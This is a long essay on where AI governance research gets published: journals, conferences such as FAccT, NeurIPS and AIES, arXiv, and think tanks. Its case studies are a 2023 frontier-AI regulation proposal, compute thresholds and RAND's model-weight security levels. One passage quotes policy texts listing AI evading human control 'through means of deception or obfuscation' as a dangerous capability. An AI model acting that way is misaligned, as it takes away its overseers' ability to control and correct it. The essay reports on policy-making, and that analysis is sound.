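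The referees at *International Security* and the other two journals judge manuscripts without knowing who wrote them, so "Superintelligence Strategy" would have lost one of its advantages, having a former head of Google as a co-author. Officials can still read an argument before refereeing is finished. Goldfarb and Lindsay, for example, had published an earlier version of theirs with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, in 2020.

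Officials may not want what journals reward. For a 2014 article in *International Studies Quarterly*, Paul Avey and Michael Desch surveyed more than 200 current and former senior national security officials in the United States. Most followed academic research to some extent, but they found formal models and statistical work less useful than case studies and knowledge of particular regions. The survey is old and covers only what officials said about their reading, not how they used it. Still, it suggests that an official would get more from Wildeford and Delaney's seven-point comparison than from the equation for a nuclear first strike, even though both make much the same argument.

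## Computer science conferences and how one chose its papers in 2026

Computer scientists publish most of their research at conferences. Authors submit by a fixed deadline and learn a few months later whether they can present the paper and publish it in the proceedings. According to FAccT's call for papers, computer scientists consider refereed proceedings as rigorous as journals. Conferences give AI governance researchers expert referees who have to finish by a set date, which student-edited law reviews and security journals don't offer.

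FAccT is the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (the ACM is a society for computing professionals). The UT Austin School of Information (2026) calls it the leading interdisciplinary venue for research on the social effects of algorithms. It met in Montréal on 25–28 June 2026.

### FAccT from January to April

The programme chairs of FAccT (2026) published a full account of how they chose that year's papers.

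| Stage | Papers | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted by 13 January | 985 | |
| Rejected without review | 52 | 5.3% of submissions |
| Reviewed | 933 | 94.7% of submissions |
| Accepted in the first round | 109 | 11.7% of papers reviewed |
| Sent back for revision | 304 | 32.6% of papers reviewed |
| Rejected or withdrawn in the first round | 520 | 55.7% of papers reviewed |
| Accepted after revision | 216 | 71.1% of papers sent back |
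| Accepted in total | 325 | 33.0% of submissions |

The chairs first rejected papers that broke the rules, for example by naming their authors or running over 14 pages. Three anonymous reviewers read each remaining paper, and an area chair, a senior researcher responsible for several papers, oversaw the process. Authors received the reviews on 20 February and had three days to reply in up to 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words. The area chairs then recommended decisions, but they did not have to follow the reviewers' scores. Some authors were confused when their papers were rejected despite good scores.

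The revision round was new. Authors had three and a half weeks to revise their papers, and the same reviewers had just over a week to read the revised versions. Final decisions came on 15 April, a week later than planned but only three months after the deadline. Two thirds of the accepted papers had gone through revision.

FAccT accepted 26.8 per cent of submissions in 2025, according to that year's chairs (FAccT, 2025). At that rate it would have accepted about 264 papers in 2026, 61 fewer than it did. The 2026 chairs attribute the higher rate to both good submissions and the revision round, and report that many papers improved a lot. Some of the 88 authors whose revised papers were rejected had done everything the reviewers asked. The chairs say that making the requested changes doesn't guarantee acceptance, because the changes can expose an older problem or leave a paper less coherent.

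A shortage of reviewers weakened FAccT's selection process. The conference had 640 reviewers, down from almost 700 in 2025, although submissions had risen by 21 per cent. Some reviewers stopped responding, and the chairs had to find emergency replacements. The chairs admit that some reviews lacked enough detail to be useful.

For 2027, the author guide from FAccT (2026) divides revisions into major and minor and moves the authors' reply to the revision stage. This saves time, but an author whose paper is rejected in the first round can no longer point out a reviewer's mistake.

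### Thirty papers on law and policy

Only 30 of the 325 accepted papers, about 9 per cent, listed law and policy as their main focus. The largest group, with 115 papers, was on evaluation.

Most of FAccT's programme is therefore about other subjects, and a legal scholar who attends will find a fairly small group of colleagues. The chairs did not publish how many papers were submitted in each area, so the figure is not evidence that reviewers are harder on legal work. Lawyers may submit few papers. The figure leaves out papers that listed law and policy as a secondary focus. An audit that finds bias in hiring software would count as evaluation, even though a regulator might find it more useful than an article on legal doctrine.

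FAccT also excludes work on "purely hypothetical concerns". A strict reading would rule out "Superintelligence Strategy", and perhaps "Law-Following AI" too, since the agents it describes did not yet exist.

### Presenting a paper without publishing it

Many law reviews and economics journals won't take a paper that has already appeared in conference proceedings. FAccT therefore lets authors choose a non-archival submission, which leaves them free to send the paper to a journal. If the conference accepts the paper, its authors present it like any other, but the proceedings contain only the title, the authors' names and the abstract. FAccT (2026) will also link to the full text on the conference website if the authors want.

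The FAccT (2026) author guide requires authors to choose between archival and non-archival publication when they register a paper, and they can't switch later. Reviewers don't know which kind they are reading, so non-archival papers have to meet the same standard. A law professor who submits a non-archival paper can therefore get three expert reports, which student editors rarely provide.

Few authors choose to publish only an abstract. In 2025, 11 accepted papers were abstract-only and 206 appeared in full. Length may be one reason. The 14-page limit allows perhaps 7,000 or 8,000 words, about a third of the median law review submission, so a lawyer would have to write a separate short version. Another reason may be that at least one author has to attend, even though only the abstract appears in the proceedings.

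AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society, accepts papers that a journal is still reviewing, provided they are non-archival, according to its 2026 call, *9th AAAI Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society*. The proceedings carry a one-page abstract and a link that must work for at least two years. An economist could therefore present a paper in October while waiting for a journal's decision. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, lets researchers present papers that machine learning and statistics journals have already accepted. *Announcing the NeurIPS 2026 Journal Track* (NeurIPS, 2026) lists 88 such papers.

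### AIES and the position-paper tracks

An author whom FAccT turned down on 15 April 2026 had three weeks to revise for the NeurIPS position-paper track and five for AIES.

| | 2026 deadline | Feature of the review | AI-written text |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAccT | 13 January | Revision and second review | Banned, except help with grammar and formatting |
| ICML position papers | 28 January | Papers must answer opposing views | Allowed, but authors are responsible for it |
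| NeurIPS position papers | 6 May | A week of discussion with reviewers | Copy-editing only |
| AIES | 21 May | Decision in eight weeks | Banned, except polishing |

AIES grew from 162 submissions in 2018 to 748 reviewed papers in 2025, according to its *Program Guide* (2025). It accepted 238 of the 748, or 32 per cent. The guide's table shows a lower acceptance rate in 2023, at 29 per cent, although the conference chairs call the 2025 selection their most competitive so far. The 2025 posters included the survey by Kim and colleagues that counted journals publishing on the EU's AI Act. For 2026, AIES scheduled a decision on 16 July, with no separate stage for authors to reply or revise.

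The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and NeurIPS mainly publish new technical results. ICML (2026) received 24,661 submissions to its main track and accepted 6,552. Both conferences also have a separate track for position papers, which argue for a view. These tracks matter more now that arXiv wants computer science position papers to pass peer review elsewhere first.

ICML lists the regulation of machine learning among its suggested topics. Its reviewers judge whether a position is clear, well supported and important, and they can recommend a paper they disagree with. Every paper must have a section on credible opposing views, and ICML encourages authors to set out who should do what next. A policy brief would also recommend next steps, but often leaves out opposing views. In one of the talks at ICML 2025, Ruth Appel argued that rules for generative AI can draw on lessons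 from the regulation of social media, according to *42nd ICML 2025* (2025) on dblp, an index of computer science papers.

NeurIPS ran its first position-paper track in 2025, and it went badly in some respects. *Reflecting on the Inaugural NeurIPS Position Paper Track* (NeurIPS, 2025) reports that the chairs accepted 40 of the 496 papers left after withdrawals and early rejections, about 8 per cent. They deliberately chose few so that each would get more attention. Authors could not reply to reviewers, only fill in a survey. *What's Next on the Position Paper Track* had explained that the organisers wanted the arguments to take place in public because position papers contain no experiments to check.

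That reasoning seems mistaken for work on policy. A reviewer who misreads a statute can get a paper rejected as easily as one who misreads an experiment, and the public never sees a debate about a rejected paper. The decisions were also late, because about 35 per cent of reviewers did not respond. For 2026, NeurIPS restored discussion between authors and reviewers and gave more weight to how well a paper argues its case (*What's new for the Position Paper Track at NeurIPS 2026*, NeurIPS, 2026). The NeurIPS call scheduled decisions for 24 September, more than four months after the deadline.

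### Disputes over AI-written text

In December 2025, FAccT (2025) announced that every submission must state whether and how its authors had used generative AI. Reviewers still suspected some authors of hiding their use. The chairs gave no figures, but reported that some reviewers spent their time policing the rule when they should have been assessing arguments. The chairs asked their successors for a systematic policy.

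The chairs described the ban on AI-written text as ACM policy, but the author guide presents it as FAccT's own addition, made because of "the values of the conference". For 2027, the guide adds that authors can't share responsibility for a paper with an AI system and that false content found during review is grounds for rejection.

Disclosure also has critics. *Who bears the cost of honesty?*, a workshop planned for FAccT 2026, warned that readers think less of people who admit to using AI, and that this affects minority groups most. If so, a rule that relies on authors to report their own AI use gives some honest authors a reason not to report it.

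NeurIPS used a detector to check position papers for AI-written text before review. In *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track*, NeurIPS (2026) announced that it would reject 178 papers, 18.4 per cent of the total, for AI-written text. For another 123, it asked the authors to prove that they had done the substantial work themselves. Together, the two groups made up nearly a third of all submissions.

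The chairs ran every paper through Pangram, the detector that Nyarko used on law reviews. They split each paper into passages of about 100 words and scored it by the share of passages that Pangram flagged. They rejected 77 papers for scoring at least 90 per cent. They also rejected 79 that scored at least 80 per cent and came from authors with several single-author submissions or another rejected paper, and 22 that scored at least 50 per cent and whose authors had denied using AI or made no statement. The chairs did not normally allow appeals for these 178 papers. For the 123 papers with scores between 80 and 90 per cent, authors could send a version history showing that they had worked out the argument before using AI on the text.

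The chairs give a good reason for the rule. AI prose can read smoothly while departing from what its authors meant, and reviewers then have to do the checking that the authors skipped. The thresholds were also fairly cautious. When the chairs tested ten papers written entirely by ChatGPT, three scored below 90 per cent.

The evidence that Pangram does not flag legitimate editing is weaker. The chairs took ten short passages from 2022 FAccT papers, which predate ChatGPT, and had an AI model edit them in various ways. Pangram flagged none of the edits that the rule allowed. But the research cited in *Above the Law* found that Pangram flagged most lightly edited abstracts. Ten passages are too few to settle a disagreement that large. Machine Heart's *When NeurIPS Flags Your Paper as AI‑Generated* (2026) describes an author's complaint on Reddit about such a rejection, and objections to relying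 on a closed-source detector. A version history is much better evidence than a score, so the chairs could reasonably have let all 301 submit one.

They also compared their results with other conferences. With Pangram's usual longer passages, 70.5 per cent of the 2026 position papers scored at least 50 per cent, against 1 per cent of FAccT papers from 2025. This probably overstates the difference, because the FAccT papers were a year older and had already passed review. The comparison within the NeurIPS track is more informative, as the share of submissions in which Pangram flagged every passage rose from 8.2 per cent in 2025 to 28.2 per cent in 2026.

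### Workshops on technical AI governance

Conferences also host workshops, which are meetings of a day or so on one subject. Workshops usually review papers more lightly than the main conference and don't count as formal publication. ICML held its first workshop on technical AI governance in 2025. In *Second Workshop on Technical AI Governance Research*, Soder and Wei proposed another for 2026 because the field still had no regular venue. The field covers the technical work that governance depends on, such as tests of AI models and controls on who can use them.

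Lisa Soder had helped make the case for this research two years earlier. *Position*, an ICML position paper by Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), compared laws and policy documents from the EU, the United States and China with what engineers could do. It found many gaps. For example, the EU and the United States required companies to report the training of very large models, but nobody had a way to verify whether such training was taking place.

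Some of the 2026 workshop papers tried to fill that gap. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes six by the institute's staff and their co-authors. In one, Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari built a classifier that recognises AI training from a chip's memory use and power consumption, without reading the data on the chip. An inspector could use it to check whether the chip's owner is keeping a promise not to train new models, without exposing the owner's secrets.

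Naci Cankaya won a best paper award for work on a related problem. An inspector could check what a data centre is running by repeating some of its calculations elsewhere, but chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how engineers set them up. If inspectors have to accept an approximate match, a cheat can hide information in the small differences. Cankaya showed that an inspector who knows the details of the setup can reproduce the results exactly, even on different hardware.

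Another of Rahman's papers estimates that a developer could train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in New York's liability bill, on less than $4 billion of hardware split into clusters too small for regulators to track. The estimate comes from simulations based on published experiments. The result suggests that a rule relying on registers of large data centres would also need to include chip tracking or whistleblower protections.

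### One paper for diplomats and researchers

A paper on talks between the United States and China went from a policy institute to FAccT within five months. The Oxford Martin School published *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke et al., 2025) as a report on 20 January 2025. The eight authors compared more than 40 government and company documents from the United States and China to find subjects on which the countries already agreed, and set aside those that were too sensitive.

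They made four recommendations, each for a different kind of meeting:

- Governments should discuss national security, including tests for dangerous capabilities and ways to keep them from non-state actors.
- Governments and companies should explore common technical standards for reliability and testing.
- Industry groups should bring in Chinese companies or set up separate talks with them, particularly on how to show where digital content came from.
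- Unofficial talks between experts, known as Track II, should take up newer ideas.

An official preparing for a meeting could use this list directly. Eight days after the report came out, BABL AI, a firm that audits AI systems, covered it in *Report Highlights Opportunities for U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Governance* (2025).

The conference version, *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), appeared on arXiv on 12 May and at FAccT in Athens in June. Its title replaced "safety" with "risks", and Lujain Ibrahim moved from sixth author to second. The paper explains how the team compared 44 documents and where the documents overlap, so other researchers can check whether the agreement is real. It also notes that one of the American documents, President Biden's executive order on AI, had been rescinded. President Trump rescinded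 it on the day the Oxford report came out.

Publishing first as a report had a drawback: reviewers could identify the authors with a quick search, because the report was online with all eight names on it before FAccT made its decision. But waiting for the conference would have kept the recommendations from officials for months. FAccT's current rules allow this order because they bar papers already published but accept preprints.

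It is unclear whether the paper influenced any talks. Before a later meeting of American and Chinese officials, Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* recommended a permanent channel with a narrow remit, modelled on an agreement under which the two countries' armed forces discuss incidents at sea. An article from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, suggested that the renewed dialogue start with misuse of AI by non-state actors. This is close to the first recommendation from Siddiqui and colleagues, but the idea could easily have come from the *International AI Safety Report*, which is the source of the article's risk categories.

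## Policy papers on arXiv and the 2023 proposal to regulate frontier AI

AI researchers follow the preprint server arXiv closely, so people who want to influence how governments regulate AI post there too. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), a white paper posted in July, proposed safety standards, reporting duties and possibly licences for developers of the most capable AI models. Three months later, a US executive order described dangerous AI in very similar words.

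### Twenty-four authors and their employers

Eight of the paper's 24 authors list an AI company among their affiliations. Four list OpenAI, two Google DeepMind, one Microsoft and one Cohere's research lab. A ninth was an OpenAI contractor while working on the paper. Three of the six lead authors worked for OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The others were Markus Anderljung, the economist Anton Korinek and Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank.

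According to a note on the first page, some authors may have only given detailed feedback or attended a workshop on a draft, and neither they nor their employers necessarily endorse every claim. Readers therefore can't tell whether OpenAI's staff supported licensing or merely commented on it. The paper thanks 35 other people for feedback, but no editor or referee had to approve it.

### Standards, reporting and licences

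Anderljung and colleagues define frontier AI as highly capable foundation models that could pose severe risks to public safety. A foundation model is one that developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks. Such a model might help a non-expert make a biological weapon, for example. Three problems make these models hard to regulate:

1. Dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, and developers may discover them only after release.
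2. Developers can't reliably stop people from misusing a model that is in wide use.
3. Models spread quickly, because some companies release them openly, rivals reproduce them and thieves can steal them.

Most existing and proposed AI rules at the time covered particular uses, such as policing or critical infrastructure. These rules would not cover a criminal who used a general-purpose model at home, and they would apply too late if someone stole a model before its release. The paper therefore proposes that governments regulate development as well as use.

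"Frontier AI Regulation" proposes that governments, companies, academics and civil society write safety standards together, and that regulators get the information they need through company reports, audits and protection for whistleblowers. To make companies comply, a government could start with voluntary certification, then give a regulator power to impose fines. The strictest option is to require a licence to release a frontier model widely, and perhaps another to develop one. A release licence would work like the approval of a new drug, while a development licence would be most like the special certificate that American law requires for experimental aircraft. The paper would reserve licences for the riskiest activities, and warns that they could be excessive for the systems of 2023.

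Under the first set of standards, developers and outside experts would test each model for dangerous capabilities and for how well developers can control it. Developers would keep checking after release, for example every three months. The results would determine what a company may do with the model. A company would need no extra restrictions to release a chatbot that answers primary-school biology questions. An assistant that helps design vaccines, but could also predict which pathogens would evade them, might go only to verified customers. If an assistant could design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture, the company should store it securely, not release it, and consider deleting it.

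### Evidence from law and machine learning

The proposal is both a legal and a technical paper. It cites rules on aircraft, banks and dangerous pathogens to show that governments already use the powers it suggests. It also cites machine learning experiments to show why governments might need those powers for AI.

To show that dangerous capabilities can emerge unexpectedly, "Frontier AI Regulation" reproduces charts in which language models suddenly learn to do arithmetic or unscramble words as they grow. Sceptics call such jumps a "mirage" caused by all-or-nothing marking. A model that gets four digits of a five-digit answer right scores zero, so steady progress looks like a leap when it gets all five. Anderljung and colleagues reply in an appendix that all-or-nothing results are often what matters, as with whether a self-driving car crashes. That is true, but if a smoother measure could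 forecast the leap, the capability would no longer be a surprise. They argue more convincingly that nobody knows in advance which smoother measure will give the right forecast.

"Frontier AI Regulation" reports that Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, and that within a week people had posted it on several websites, against Meta's terms. Stanford researchers then used it to build an imitation of ChatGPT for less than $600. According to a footnote, such imitations seem to fall short of the originals.

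This evidence supports the claims about surprise and spread better than the claim about severe danger. The paper says that no model then in use appeared to have the dangerous capabilities it describes, so its case for regulation depends on a forecast. Student editors at a law review could have checked the statutes, and conference referees could have checked the experiments, but few venues have people who can do both.

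### How a compute threshold works

A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which legal duties apply to a model. In another appendix, Anderljung and colleagues suggest 10²⁶ operations as one option, though they make no definite recommendation. That was probably more than anyone had used on a single model by then. They like that a threshold is simple and objective, and that a developer can tell in advance whether a planned model will cross it. Anyone who can pay for that much computing can probably also afford to comply.

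*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), also posted on arXiv seven months later, makes the fuller argument for regulating through computing power. Sastry, Heim and colleagues point out that people can easily copy data, algorithms and trained models, whereas chips are physical objects. Large training runs need thousands of chips in data centres that are easy to notice, and only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so regulators can count them and control who gets them.

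Suppose a company trains a model on 25,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly that of Nvidia's H100. Chips spend part of a training run waiting for data, so suppose they average 40 per cent of their top speed. Together they perform

25,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 10¹⁹ operations a second

and reach 10²⁶ operations after 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. This takes about 69 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $139 million, which is consistent with the 2023 paper's estimate of "nearly or more than $100 million".

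The company can also work out the total from its plans. Sastry and colleagues list the size of the model and the amount of data among the things that determine how much compute training needs. A common rule of thumb is six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a word or part of a word) of training data. A model with a trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs

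6 × 10¹² × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁵ operations

and stays just below the line. With 17 trillion tokens it would cross it. A company that wants to avoid the rules can therefore train on slightly less data.

A fixed threshold also becomes less useful as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years, and the rule will no longer cover it. Anderljung and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold over time to match. But a training run just above the lower threshold would cost about $17 million at the same prices, so the rule would start to cover developers who can't easily afford to comply.

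They also identify a loophole. One company could train a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations and release it openly, and another could train it further with 5 × 10²⁵. The resulting model would exceed the threshold, although neither company did so alone. To address this, they propose minimal conditions on the open release of models that are ten or a hundred times below the threshold.

Sastry and colleagues accept that some specialised models could be dangerous with far less compute, but want regulators to leave small-scale computing alone and deal with those models in other ways. Sara Hooker, one of the 2023 paper's 24 authors, went further in 2024, arguing that the thresholds governments had adopted were short-sighted because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing.

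### The executive order, the EU AI Act and state laws

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI, which President Trump later rescinded. It required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including how the companies protected the models and the results of safety tests.

Both the number and the reporting duty appear in the 2023 paper, but the order's wording is better evidence of a link between the two. The order gives three examples of dangerous capabilities: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". Anderljung and colleagues had given four examples in July. Three of them match the order's, in the same sequence, and the last includes the phrase "through means of deception and obfuscation". The order leaves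 out only their example of personalised disinformation. The match is very unlikely to be a coincidence, but the order doesn't cite its sources. Officials may have borrowed from the paper, or both texts may draw on an earlier one.

The 2023 paper also drew on the EU's AI Act, citing the European Parliament's draft, which already had rules for foundation models. The final Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The company in the worked example would reach that threshold in under twelve days, for about $14 million. Developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties resemble the paper's standards, but also many other proposals from 2023.

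In 2024 the European Commission made Anderljung a vice-chair of one of the groups drafting the code of practice that explains how developers can comply with the Act. Anderljung could therefore bring ideas from the paper into the code, though many other people also shaped the text.

The state measures resemble the 2023 paper but may not derive from it. California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, as does the New York liability bill, which also requires a training cost above $100 million. Both numbers appear in a footnote to the paper, but by 2025 the first could have come from the executive order, and $100 million is a natural round figure. None of these measures adopted the paper's strictest idea, a licence to develop or release a model.

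Citations in other research add little independent support. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) cites the 2023 proposal for its overview of possible requirements, alongside the executive order and the EU Act, but Anderljung and Jonas Schuett, two of the 24 people who wrote the proposal, also co-wrote the later paper. The compute paper supports regulating compute, but its support is not independent either, because six of its 19 authors had co-written the proposal and four more had commented on it.

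### Whether the companies wrote rules for themselves

The most serious objection to the proposal is that it could protect the companies whose staff helped write it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the US Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, two months before the paper appeared. In a July essay, Jeremy Howard, a machine learning researcher who gave feedback on the paper, argued that licensing would concentrate power in a few companies and governments.

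Anderljung and colleagues themselves warn that regulators who depend on companies for expertise may end up favouring those companies, and that licences could centralise power in the firms that hold them. They suggest hiring independent experts, involving many interest groups and making officials wait before they take jobs in the industry. They also suggest subsidising small developers and exempting models below the threshold.

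The exemption works well for start-ups and universities, because very few of them could spend $100 million on one model. The proposal would also impose audits and possible licences on the companies that employed many of its authors, so it does not obviously favour them. But a large company can absorb such costs more easily than a new rival about to reach the frontier.

The paper's caution about open release is more concerning, because restrictions on open release would have hurt Meta more than OpenAI, and none of the 24 authors worked for Meta. In 2023, OpenAI mainly sold access to models that it kept on its own servers, while Meta let researchers download LLaMA. The argument for caution may still be right, since nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. But a referee from outside the industry could at least have asked for a fuller discussion of who would gain from the restrictions.

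### What arXiv accepts

arXiv's moderators are volunteers with advanced degrees in their subjects. They check whether a paper meets scholarly standards, interests researchers and is in the right category. According to *Policies for specific content types*, arXiv typically refuses opinion pieces, proposals for future research and information about political causes.

On 31 October 2025, arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* that computer science review articles and position papers must first pass peer review at a journal or conference. Neither type had ever been on arXiv's official list of accepted content, according to The Decoder, but moderators could accept them at their discretion. 404 Media reported that moderators had done so when a paper was of academic interest and came from a known researcher. By 2025 arXiv was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, many of them little more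 than annotated bibliographies easily generated with AI.

The rule probably affects AI governance more than most of computer science. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) examined about 138,000 computer science papers and found that those on "safety research" and "sociology & political science" were more likely than others to be reviews. The topic labels came from a database, and two of the 20 papers checked had the wrong label.

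*AI-Augmented Research* (2026) objects to the rule with a mathematical model. It supposes that people learn what a field thinks from an AI summary that follows the majority of papers, and that some papers merely repeat an AI system's mistaken answer. Reviewers who rely on AI may then reject careful papers that disagree with it. The summary is right only if

s < 1 − 1/(q(1 + r))

where s is the share of papers that repeat the AI, q is the chance that a careful paper is right, and r is the chance that a dissenting paper is accepted. Suppose careful papers are right 90 per cent of the time. If a server takes everything, r is 1 and the summary is correct as long as fewer than 44 per cent of papers repeat the AI. If reviewers reject half of the dissenting papers, the limit falls to 26 per cent.

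The model shows how peer review could make a shared mistake harder to correct. But it applies best to factual questions with one right answer, and whether governments should license AI developers isn't that kind of question. It also doesn't solve arXiv's practical problem of needing volunteers to look at every submission.

*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, almost double the number two years earlier, and that they generated nearly 9,000 support tickets. Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each submitter to two papers a month, with no more than three under consideration at once. It calls the limit a stopgap while it improves its moderation.

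arXiv made two other changes earlier in the year. Gault (2026) reports that since January new authors have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author, whereas an academic email address used to be enough. This could make it harder for a lawyer or former official who knows no arXiv authors to submit a paper. CERN Courier (2026) reports that authors who submit unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that don't exist, now risk a one-year suspension.

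### Whether arXiv would take the 2023 paper today

arXiv would probably refuse *Frontier AI Regulation* today unless it had passed peer review elsewhere. The paper calls itself a white paper, argues for a policy and reports no new experiment. Its authors could point out that arXiv still accepts research on the social effects of technology, and a sympathetic moderator might agree. The compute paper would face the same difficulty, since it combines a survey of the subject with an argument for using compute to govern AI.

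On the 2026 conference calendar, peer review would have delayed the 2023 proposal by about nine months. A paper finished in early July would have missed the deadlines for NeurIPS and AIES. If submitted to FAccT the following January, it would have received a decision in April, which for the 2023 paper would have been more than five months after the executive order. FAccT would also have required cutting the paper from almost 40 pages to 14, and might have rejected the subject as too hypothetical.

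The monthly submission limit would hardly have mattered for the 2023 proposal, because its 24 authors could easily have taken turns submitting. The limit applies to the person who submits, and telescoper (2026), an astronomy blogger, expects large collaborations to get round it this way. It is a bigger problem for someone who writes alone or uploads papers for a whole institute. Rejected papers also count towards the limit, as theHigherGeometer (2026) noted, so if a moderator rejects a policy paper as opinion, its author loses half the month's allowance.

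Other repositories still take such papers, at least from some authors. SSRN might, if its staff don't class the paper as a "framework". The Stanford Digital Repository advertised itself to computer scientists affected by the 2025 rule. It gives papers a permanent identifier immediately, but only for Stanford authors. SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, adopted an AI policy in March 2026. Cohen (2026), who helped draft it, wants to keep out low-quality AI text without spending too long on each paper, and to help independent researchers who need guidance.

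"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" could have appeared on the Centre for the Governance of AI's website instead of on arXiv the day it was finished. Officials would probably still have found it, since they rarely need arXiv to hear about a proposal from OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff. Machine learning researchers, who were best able to check its technical claims, would have been less likely to see it.

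## Think-tank reports and RAND's security levels for AI models

Think tanks study public policy and publish most of their work themselves, mainly for officials. No outside editor can refuse a report, so its quality depends on whom the think tank hires and whom it asks to review the draft. In May 2024 RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and five co-authors, which sets out five levels of security for AI models. Google now uses the levels in its safety policy, and the EU's code of practice for AI developers cites the report.

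### Why thieves would want the weights

A model's weights are the numbers that hold what it learned in training. RAND (2024) cites estimates that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Running such a model costs about half a cent per 750 words, so a thief who copied the weights would avoid most of the expense and could use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

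RAND concentrated on weights partly because they are easier to protect than a model's design. An engineer can remember a design, and many colleagues need to know it. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, and most staff can use the model without being able to copy them. The report doesn't cover misuse by ordinary customers, or models that anyone can download.

### From 32 interviews to five levels

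RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked at leading AI companies and four more had done so in the past. The others were six national security officials, six security specialists from industry and two experts on threats from employees. Nevo's team also read academic papers, official guidance and commercial security reports. They then built the levels in four steps:

1. They defined five groups of attackers, from amateurs to the most capable states.
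2. They listed 38 ways to steal weights and looked for real cases of each.
3. They asked the experts to score how feasible each method was for each group, from 1 to 5. The experts saw draft scores, suggested corrections and met in workshops to discuss them.
4. They put each protective measure in the lowest level that needs it.

If a method scored 1 for amateurs and opportunistic hackers but 3 for criminal gangs, defences against it would start at security level 3. RAND then adjusted the lists on the experts' advice, for example by adding backup protection in case one defence fails.

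Nobody outside RAND can recalculate the scores. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, often in words or ranges, so RAND had to judge what the central opinion was. For a few methods that only states use, it relied on what several experts said because the evidence isn't public.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, basic staff training |
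| SL2 | Most opportunistic professionals | Guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Approval by more than one person for sensitive access |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, specialised hardware |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network with no outside connection |

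SL3 requires two independent layers of protection, SL4 requires four, and SL5 requires eight. RAND describes the first four levels as likely to stop the attackers they are meant to stop, but says only that someone "could plausibly" claim this for SL5. It thought SL5 was unachievable in 2024 and would probably require help from national security agencies.

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, and disagreed more at each higher level. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some wanted companies to give at most a few dozen people access to the weights, which others considered unnecessary or impractical. A company could therefore adopt every SL4 measure and some experts might still doubt that it had reached SL4.

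### Google's levels and the EU's list of measures

Each level has a goal (the kind of attacker it should stop) and a benchmark (a list of measures). In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added recommended security levels to its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on safeguards for more capable models. The current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), defines them as goals "in line with the corresponding level" in RAND's framework. In a footnote, Google says it isn't adopting the benchmarks and quotes RAND's warning that they are not a complete standard.

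Google recommends level 3 for a model that has substantially sped up AI development, and level 4 for one that can do all the work of any of its AI research teams at similar cost. It can accept weaker security in some cases, for example if similar models from other companies are no better protected. It thinks its recommendations will work only if the whole industry follows them.

Google recommends a security level of "2+", which RAND never defined, for models that could help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation. The newsletter post *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes this as a higher standard than before. The level starts from SL2 and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state. But RAND's SL3 already covers these attackers, and some of Google's examples, such as staff dedicated to insider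 risk, resemble RAND's SL3 measures. An official who reads "2+" could reasonably think that protection against insiders starts only at SL3.

The EU code seems to have lost its reference to a specific RAND security level during drafting. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote a sample safety framework for companies to adapt. One version requires security that meets "at least RAND SL3". This is apparently the version that METR (2025) says followed the third draft of the EU code, so the draft may have set the same minimum.

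The final code, from July 2025, sets no minimum security level. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires each developer to name the attackers it intends to stop, then report how far its measures follow international standards or other guidance, "such as the RAND Securing AI Model Weights report".

RAND's benchmarks fared better. Seven of the code's eight access controls for keeping intruders off a company's network also appear in RAND's benchmarks, several in the same words, such as "restrictions on device and account sharing". The code also includes two measures that RAND introduces only at SL4: protecting the weights with special hardware while the model is running, and testing employees' integrity. The report is very probably the source, although people involved in the drafting could also have passed on its ideas. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published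 by the research group FAR.AI, lists RAND among the organisations that took part in the drafting.

OpenAI's framework does not tie its security controls to RAND's levels, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025). The institute checked for this, which suggests that the levels had become a common yardstick.

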